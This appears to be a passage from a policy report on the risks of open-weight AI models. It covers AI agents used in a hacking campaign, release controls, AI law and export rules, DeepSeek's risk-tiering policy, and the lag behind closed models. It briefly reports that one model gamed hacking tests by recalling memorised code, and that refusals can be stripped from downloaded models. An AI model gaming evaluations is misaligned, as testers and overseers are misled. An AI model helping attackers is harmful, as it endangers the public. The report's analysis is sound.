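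The campaign began on 17 October. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations over the next 11 days, and that a single ARTEX controller operated against targets in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. When one approach failed, the agents tried another, mostly using familiar techniques. A human operator gave them instructions in Chinese when a decision was needed.

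Nine confirmed intrusions out of more than 200 targets is under 5%, and ministries have probably suffered worse from spies working by hand. The change seems to be in the number of targets. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that the method probably lets one operator use more techniques against more targets at once than manual work would. That is a rise in N, the number of attempts, in the formula N × s × (1 − c), and it would not show up in a test that measures only how often a model succeeds. CrowdStrike had not seen this group use AI before, and the group's list of targets has grown.

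The campaign is good evidence that a model from an open-weight developer is useful to spies, but much weaker evidence that the campaign depended on the weights being public. It is unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid a company to run it, and whether it had altered the model at all. If it used a hosted service, the provider could in principle have noticed and cut it off. The group could perhaps have used closed models too. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that, judging by its documentation, ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

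It also does not show that AI now hacks by itself. Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. He called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers. That is still a concern, because a tool that lets unsophisticated people break into nine organisations in 11 days adds considerably to what they can do. Google's researchers have also seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies are still circulating.

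Some developers have started to reduce a model's hacking ability itself, which users cannot restore just by removing its refusals. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking functions before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They quote the founder of an AI safety company, who says that removing offensive hacking material from training is a good compromise but that no method can eliminate the risk. Testers of such a model would still have to try training the skills back in, much as OpenAI tried to add them to gpt-oss.

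### Predicting the first major attack

None of these measurements shows how a catastrophe would come about. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack using hacking, biology or chemistry. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. The paper describes two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may happen.

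In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. He thinks such an event will happen eventually, and that there may be a credible risk within a year or two, "if not now". He is less certain about biology and chemistry than about hacking, because researchers publish less about them and nobody has yet carried out a major attack.

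Casper also expects the first very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He reasons that a closed developer's safeguards work quite well in combination, while an open-weight developer has far fewer reliable options. An attack that relied on a closed model with excellent safeguards would prove him wrong. But many people would take such an attack as proof that the safeguards had been poor, so testing the prediction requires a standard for good safeguards set beforehand. The prediction would also come true if the attackers used a poorly protected closed model, but that outcome wouldn't support restricting open weights.

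Stating predictions in advance stops either side from reinterpreting an attack afterwards to suit its case. A record of the attack would be better evidence on marginal risk than anything available now if it showed which model the attackers used, where they ran it, whether they had altered it, and what they could have done without it.

The first major attack might not involve hacking, biology or chemistry, because terrorists have generally preferred weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. In interviews for the Homeland Security News Wire article, 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they had used major AI systems to make bombs deadlier, operate captured weapons, and work out why attacks had failed. One former commander explained the appeal: "Trial and error can kill you". These uses have not yet produced a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies worry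 about. But a bomb that kills 51 people would meet Casper's threshold, and a developer who had tested a model only for help with pathogens and hacking would not know how much the model could help the bomb's makers.

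## Controlling the release instead of the use

People who rely on governance can concede that nobody will see what a user does with a downloaded model, and that the user will get past its refusals. They can still reply that governance acts earlier, when a developer decides whether to publish the weights. Anyone who replies this way rejects a premise of the objection to relying on governance, namely that somebody will publish a dangerous model and no authority will prevent it.

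### Alternatives to a public download

Seger and colleagues made an early case for controlling release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that the risks of openly releasing some models likely to appear soon might outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish those models' weights, at least at first. They also looked for other ways to achieve the benefits of openness.

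Tse and colleagues cite that work and describe several options between a closed service and a public download. In a staged release, the developer gives a few people access, watches what happens, and then expands access. Under structured access, vetted researchers and auditors study the model in a controlled setting. With a controlled download, approved users receive their own copy of the model.

A controlled download gives researchers the most freedom, but it depends on every recipient keeping the weights private. Meta tried a similar approach in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model it offered to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

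A developer might also publish only part of a model. In some recent experiments, researchers trained a model so that selected capabilities ended up in separate modules, which the developer can remove before release. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale so far.

The US government considered restrictions in 2024 and decided against them for the time being. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that July. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if models crossed them.

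That was a reasonable position when the best open-weight models could do little to help an attacker. It also meant that the government had to notice the danger before a developer published the model. *Beyond the Binary* instead puts the burden on the developer, proposing tiers of release in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe.

### What the law requires before publication

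The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and business customers. It exempts companies from this requirement if they publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation to the list. Providers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues point out that an open licence does not exempt providers from these duties.

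None of this requires a developer to get permission before publishing. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask for a model to be withdrawn or recalled, which works for a hosted model but doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. EU law therefore controls release mainly by making careless releases expensive, which works best on companies that have European customers to lose.

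The Act covers altered copies less well. A person who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who uploads a large model with its refusals removed would probably not count as a provider.

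American export law has mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule had a broad exclusion for models with public weights. A developer could therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign company but not to release it to everybody. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

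The government has since acted more forcefully against a closed developer. The June 2026 directive required a licence for access by any foreign person, even one inside the United States, and led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The licence requirement treated use of a hosted model as an export. Khawam notes that the directive's legal basis is disputed.

The same approach would work very differently for downloads than for accounts. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that export controls on open models would require developers to check each user's identity, which would destroy what makes the models open. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

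China's regulation long focused on AI services offered to the public within the country. But in October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce published a draft export ban. According to Ding and Anderson, it would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Large language models that officials considered "world-leading" could also face limits on overseas deployment.

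In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. If the final rules treat publication as export, they could in effect ban developers from publishing the best Chinese models at all, because a file on the open internet can't be kept inside China. But the draft could change, and officials would still have to decide which models are world-leading.

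### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese government had been considering limits for some months. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report from early July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for one kind of programming. No Chinese model had done this before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). On 17 July President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned of the risks.

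Some officials in Washington suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, they presented these as retaliation for Chinese companies' suspected distillation of American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a better one.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two leading American developers both favoured more scrutiny of open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules that mainly hurt their competitors.

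The industry letter against restrictions followed on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compared open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported that more than 50 companies were behind the letter by 28 July, and the number later passed 70. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic came under pressure for declining to sign.

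Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military domination or repression. He argued that it would not matter whether that government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

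He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thought open-weight models could pose a greater risk of these than closed ones. But he pointed out that such attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. Banning those businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing to stop the attackers.

Amodei proposed three other measures. He wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and action against large-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. He also wanted mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

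Testing restrains a developer only if someone can stop the release of a model that fails. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* reports that Amodei called in June for governments to have that power over frontier models. Together, the two proposals would let governments block the release of individual models. This is much narrower than a ban on all open weights, but the release of a model that failed would still be banned.

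Giving open and closed models an identical test could also be misleading. A closed model may be safe enough because of its classifiers and account checks, which an attacker with a downloaded copy of an open model would not face. Testing both models with those protections would understate the open model's risk, while testing both without them would overstate the closed model's. The test has to examine each model as attackers would encounter it, and an open-weight model will then fail at capability levels where a closed one passes. Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, but the design of the test will partly determine the answer in advance.

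The larger difficulty is that American law can require tests of American models but can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its own. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese Communist Party's cooperation. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too.

A Tech Policy Press article took a similar view of the July campaign. It argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't mean they should be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

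### The rules developers have written for themselves

DeepSeek had seemed the least likely company to accept limits. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for releasing its v3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some, since South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported that the company did internal evaluations without publishing them. In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that even its most powerful models would be open.

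On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, in Аргументы и факты, contrasts this document with that promise. For the first time, the company formally reserved the right to keep a model's weights private because of risk. It announced no plan to close any particular model and said it remained committed to open weights.

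The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each of these areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with others and places it at one of three levels. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the levels as follows:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
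| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, strict mitigation, a test without guardrails and explicit approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | No publication unless the company documents a sufficient margin of safety between the remaining risk and its red lines |

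DeepSeek's red lines mark outcomes it considers unacceptable. At L3, the remaining risk must be far enough below a red line to allow for mistakes, which makes sense when nobody can reverse the decision to release. If DeepSeek can't show this, it can delay the release, substitute another version, or reduce the model's capabilities, according to Inc. Russia. At L2, an internal ethics committee gives approval.

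Two features of the policy address problems that downloading creates. DeepSeek will test models it is considering for download with the protections of its hosted service switched off. Permission to offer a model through the company's website or programming interface also does not include permission to release its weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. DeepSeek could therefore offer a model to the public as a service without letting anyone download it.

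The main weakness of DeepSeek's policy is that the company applies it to itself. DeepSeek documents the margin of safety internally, so outsiders may never see how large it was. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek's admission that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. The same article cites a SemiAnalysis count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, had published safety test results. A written policy improves on that record, but the first useful evidence that it works will be a case in which DeepSeek withholds a model it has a commercial reason to release.

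In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI produced in November, Tse and colleagues argue more explicitly about where to set the limits. They ask developers to weigh four dimensions together. Deployment environment is the setting in which a model runs and the oversight available there. Threat source covers the people or faults that could cause harm. Enabling capability is what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what a society can absorb, so a release that is acceptable in a country with good defences may not be in one without them.

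Some researchers conclude that a given capability should trigger restrictions sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one. The developer of a closed model can choose who uses it, but anyone can download an open-weight model, from ordinary users to well-funded teams with specialist data.

The formula N × s × (1 − c) shows how much stricter the trigger might need to be. In the earlier invented example, a company's monitoring and the police together were barely enough to keep mass-casualty attacks to one a century when each unhindered attempt had a 2% chance of success. Without the monitoring, which stopped 90% of attempts, society could tolerate only a 0.2% chance, so the trigger for publishing a model would have to be ten times stricter than the trigger for hosting it. If monitoring stopped only half the attempts, the publishing trigger would have to be twice as strict. The right gap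 between the two triggers therefore depends on what share of attempts closed developers actually stop.

Tse and colleagues don't quantify the four dimensions, and two developers could apply them to the same model and disagree. But the framework does set a response for each zone: developers may fully publish models in the green zone, while the yellow zone calls for a restricted or staged release and the red zone for suspension. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI gave the model first to vetted security partners, then offered it as a service, and published the weights last.

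Other Chinese companies have gone further in some cases. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although Qwen is one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities before publishing them. Bloomberg's reporters connect these decisions to the draft export ban, which suggests that a restriction on releases can start to work before it becomes law.

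### A threshold that rises when rivals publish

DeepSeek's two boundaries depend on what other companies have done. This makes them easy to apply, since comparing two models on a test is simpler than deciding how much help with a pathogen is too much. But the boundaries move as other models improve.

Suppose models get a score out of 100 for their usefulness to someone making a biological weapon, and careful analysis would put the red line at 70. The best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed one 80. DeepSeek has a new model that scores 72. This is L2, so the company has to compare the model with its red lines and should decide not to publish it. Then a rival with no such policy publishes a model that scores 75. DeepSeek's model hasn't changed, but it is now below the strongest open-weight model and therefore L1, so the published levels allow the company to release it.

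A company that published only L1 models could never raise this ceiling, because L1 models are by definition weaker than something already available. The ceiling rises when someone publishes an L2 or L3 model. The red-line analysis would keep the ceiling low if every capable developer followed the policy honestly, but a release by one that did not would loosen the rule for all the others.

The upper boundary moves too. When OpenAI or Anthropic launches a better closed model, the global frontier rises, and a model that would have been L3 may become L2. A developer that always trails the frontier by a few months might never have to meet the strictest condition, however dangerous its models became. Control over its releases would then depend on the ethics committee's judgement at L2.

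DeepSeek could reply that a second model of the same ability adds little risk. This is often true, but a much smaller model can add risk because more people can run it. Kimi K3 needs a server full of expensive chips. If a model scored slightly lower but ran on a laptop, people could use it without going through a data centre operator who might refuse them. A comparison of capabilities alone would still put that model at L1.

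The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI partly shares this problem. It recommends the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. But a model well below the frontier of 2028 might be more dangerous than anything available in 2026. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether their thresholds are still appropriate, though a simpler remedy would be to keep the comparison with rivals and add a fixed red line at every level, which developers could not justify crossing by pointing to a competitor's release.

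### One permissive developer is enough

Control of release fails for a given capability as soon as one organisation publishes a model that has it. Suppose ten developers can build a dangerous model, and each decides independently, with a 90% chance of holding it back. The chance that all ten hold it back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With three developers, it is about 73%.

China alone has many open-weight developers, which Meinhardt and Nong describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) as a diverse group with different commercial strategies. A company that has fallen behind may have the most to gain from publishing its model's weights, since a free model attracts attention that its paid service can't. And if DeepSeek stops releasing models that customers can run privately, its competitors have a reason to supply them.

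*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, raises this objection against American restrictions. It asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anthropic limited access to the model, but R Street argues that the limits did not hold for long.

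The independence assumption is too pessimistic in one respect, because developers in the same country answer to the same government. A binding Chinese rule would affect Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai together, so the independent decision-makers might be closer to two or three governments than to ten companies. A voluntary policy has much less effect because it binds only the company that adopts it. A permissive country also matters more than a permissive company, since restraint elsewhere would achieve little if a capable developer could move there.

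A company can also lose control of a model's weights without choosing to release them. An employee might leak them, or an intruder might steal them. LLaMA's weights leaked through a program for approved users, and a state intelligence service could attempt a much more difficult theft. A state that stole a dangerous model would probably keep it for its own use. That would be bad, but less so than a public leak by an activist or a boastful hacker, which would make the model available to any terrorist. Controlling release therefore requires good security at every company that holds such a model, including companies that would have preferred to release it.

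A single careless release can also be enough. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. It emerged only after the release that the model could produce sexual images of children.

### Whether a government may license weights

In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards.

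The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the source code online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

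Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to weights. A court might decide that weights are more like a machine than an article, because nobody can read billions of learned numbers the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works. The argument for protection is that researchers publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them.

Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate some of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed. A rule against publishing models that demonstrably help people make pathogens could rely on the same distinction, but one that let officials refuse a licence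 for any model they disliked would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

The government has also blocked the publication of dangerous information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after other people published similar material. Control of release could fail in the same way if a single developer chose to release its model's weights.

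The constitutional objection is therefore strongest against broad licensing and weaker against mandatory tests with narrow, published criteria. It applies only in the United States, and most of the leading open-weight models now come from other countries. It could still stop an American government from accepting an international agreement that required licences.

### What people would lose

Withholding weights gives power to whoever keeps them. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Sacks's charge that Amodei uses fear of AI to obtain stringent rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if open competitors disappeared, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false. Anthropic has also called most of those competitors' products a public good, which a company trying to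 eliminate them would be unlikely to do.

The policy can still have the effect Sacks describes. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. The size of this effect depends on the threshold at which the rules apply. A rule that covered every model would ruin small developers, whereas one that covered only models near the frontier would affect companies that already spend heavily on training and could afford the tests. Regulators would need to revise the threshold as training got cheaper, or the rule would gradually cover the start-ups it was meant to spare.

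Research would suffer too. People who study how models work internally, or who develop safeguards that resist tampering, often need the weights. Structured access could give them much of what they need, provided the developer could not admit only friendly researchers. They could also keep studying older open-weight models, although the findings might not apply to the newest ones.

Structured access does not protect sovereignty. A government or hospital that depends on a hosted model can lose access overnight, as customers in allied countries did when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it doesn't need a foreign company's permission to keep using it. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. When release is controlled, officials in Washington or Beijing decide which models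 a country without its own frontier developer may use.

These losses are serious if governments withhold every advanced model, but much smaller if they withhold only those that cross a red line. Most hospitals don't need a model that can help design a pathogen. Hacking is a harder case because the same skills help a country's defenders. A government that couldn't download a strong model might have to ask a rival power for help protecting its networks.

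### Why the incentives may be converging

A large advantage of controlling release rather than use is that it involves far fewer people. Millions of people can run a model, but only a few organisations can train one near the frontier. They need huge numbers of advanced chips, staff with rare skills and a great deal of electricity, none of which is easy to hide. SemiAnalysis counted nine leading companies in China, few enough for a ministry to summon them all to a meeting.

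Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would help limit how many organisations get close to the frontier. Distillation lets a developer build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow, so more organisations could get close if it remained easy. However, chip controls also give developers a reason to publish weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese companies short of chips find it hard to serve many users while also training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the hardware for serving users.

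Webster thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing, by law or otherwise. It follows that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They also had reasons to favor open release, which spread the use of Chinese technology around the world, helped start-ups find investors and staff, and undercut expensive American competitors.

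He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitors its internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks a threat to China's computer networks might change them, though it evidently hadn't by August. British and American government testers had rated recent Chinese models well behind the frontier in hacking ability.

The draft export ban came two months later, and Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek all became more cautious soon afterwards. A prediction made in July that China would publish whatever it could build would have been wrong by December. The draft ban and the companies' caution are quite good evidence that incentives have shifted. The Chinese government once saw publication as an easy way to gain influence, but it now has a reason to keep its best models at home. Companies that expect a ban also have a reason to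 hold back before it arrives.

Safety may not be the main motive, though. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking groups in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. A state that withholds a hacking model for this reason would keep it from extortionists but might still give it to its own spies. Beijing could also lift the restriction if it decided that publishing the model would hurt its rivals more than itself.

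The shared interest ought to be strongest for biology, since no government could expect to keep a pandemic from reaching its own people. Yet the specific bans that Ding and Anderson describe in the Chinese draft concern hacking. Unless the final rules are broader, they might not cover a model that was good at biology but not world-leading overall. DeepSeek's policy covers biological threats and judges them separately from a model's general ranking, but it binds only DeepSeek. For now, keeping such a model from the public depends on each capable developer testing for the danger and deciding to withhold the model. A binding rule on biology in both countries would be much harder for one company to undo, and even if it held only for a limited time, it would give defenders longer to prepare.

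## How long defenders have and what they can do in that time

Even if governance can't control which models are released, people who rely on it can still argue that better defences will limit the harm. If hospitals, software companies and health authorities can withstand an attack, it matters much less who has the model that helped to plan it. Closed models usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives defenders some warning. That warning is enough only if defenders can put protections in place before open-weight models catch up.

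### The case for resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling which models people build and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore calls for society to adapt as well, reducing the harm to expect from a capability that has already spread. Its measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. In the hospital's case, fear of prison may deter the extortionist, a patch may keep his program out of the network, and backups let the staff go on treating patients if it gets in.

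Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because the text may be much the same. An email filter or a browser can check where the message came from and where its link leads, whichever tool wrote it. They also distrust attempts to keep AI in a few hands. They expect such attempts to fail as training gets cheaper, and argue that concentrating AI this way would leave everyone depending on a few companies not to make a mistake.

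The same essay predicts that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where errors are dangerous. This is a problem for the case for resilience, because defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for reading scans may also take years to adopt it for defending its network, while procurement rules and patient safety don't slow an extortionist. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the hospital needn't do much itself, because its software suppliers can find the flaws and send out updates. How well that answer works depends partly on timing.

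### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to find the earliest closed model that matched an open-weight model's test score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one general score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points.

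For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had scored just below that, but Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months.

A defender preparing for open-weight models as good as GPT-5 would have counted from August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.0. GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of that score the following April, and Kimi K2.6 passed it two weeks later, so the defender had about eight months. The same set of scores gives five months or eight, depending on the starting point, because closed models advance in jumps and open-weight models often score between one closed model and the next. The longer figure is the useful one for planning, but nobody can calculate it for the newest closed model until an open-weight model catches up.

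yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found the same difficulty in another general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a version of GPT from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and the 3.4 months say nothing about how long those last nine points will take.

The best-documented estimate for hacking comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested the models on 70 self-contained tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The open-weight models of January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

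Much of the spread comes from the type of task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on networks. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and figures for the same model from CAISI, the American testing body, support this warning. In CAISI's comparisons, GLM-5.2 was four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

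Even within hacking, estimates of how far its successor, GLM-5.3, lags differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put it about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind, using an index built from a different set of hacking tests.

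Some of these tests may also measure memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, but this won't help it with software it has never seen. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether the effect makes the measured gap too small or too large.

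### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The leaders may keep their advantage even if others are only a few months behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains why. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls. More developers can then afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. Every developer also gets better performance for the same money, which it calls the performance effect.

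Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and that cost halves every year. Three years later, a developer with $12.5 million can train an equally good model, while a developer that still spends $100 million gets a more capable one that would have cost $800 million at the start. Pilz and his co-authors conclude that the biggest investors will tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and that governments should use this warning to prepare for those capabilities becoming common.

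Publishing weights makes the access effect much stronger, because only one developer has to pay for training and everyone else pays only to run the model, which can be very cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

The performance effect gives defenders a better model than attackers have, provided the leading developers give defenders access. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. A bank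 searching its own systems for flaws would benefit a good deal from that lead. The lead helps much less against an attack that needs only a fixed level of skill, such as one using a pathogen, because having a better model does not make the pathogen less deadly.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It means the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. Toner thinks that permanently stopping capabilities from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell. She would rather governments treat the buffer as a deadline and use it to build defences.

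Society is exposed for the time it takes to notice the capability, plus the time it takes to put the defence in place, minus the lag. The table assumes that defenders start work one month after a closed model first shows the capability. The times for the three defences are invented.

| Defence | Time it takes | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and repairing widely used software | 5 months | Exposed for 2 months | Ready 1 month early |
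| Passing and enforcing a law on DNA orders | 18 months | Exposed for 15 months | Exposed for 12 months |
| Replacing old hospital equipment | 36 months | Exposed for 33 months | Exposed for 30 months |

The disputed difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag therefore matters a lot for software repairs but hardly at all for defences that take years. Those can be ready in time only if somebody begins them before the capability appears. Assuming a one-month start is generous, since the developer must test for the capability, find it and tell the people who need to know.

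### What happened after Mythos Preview

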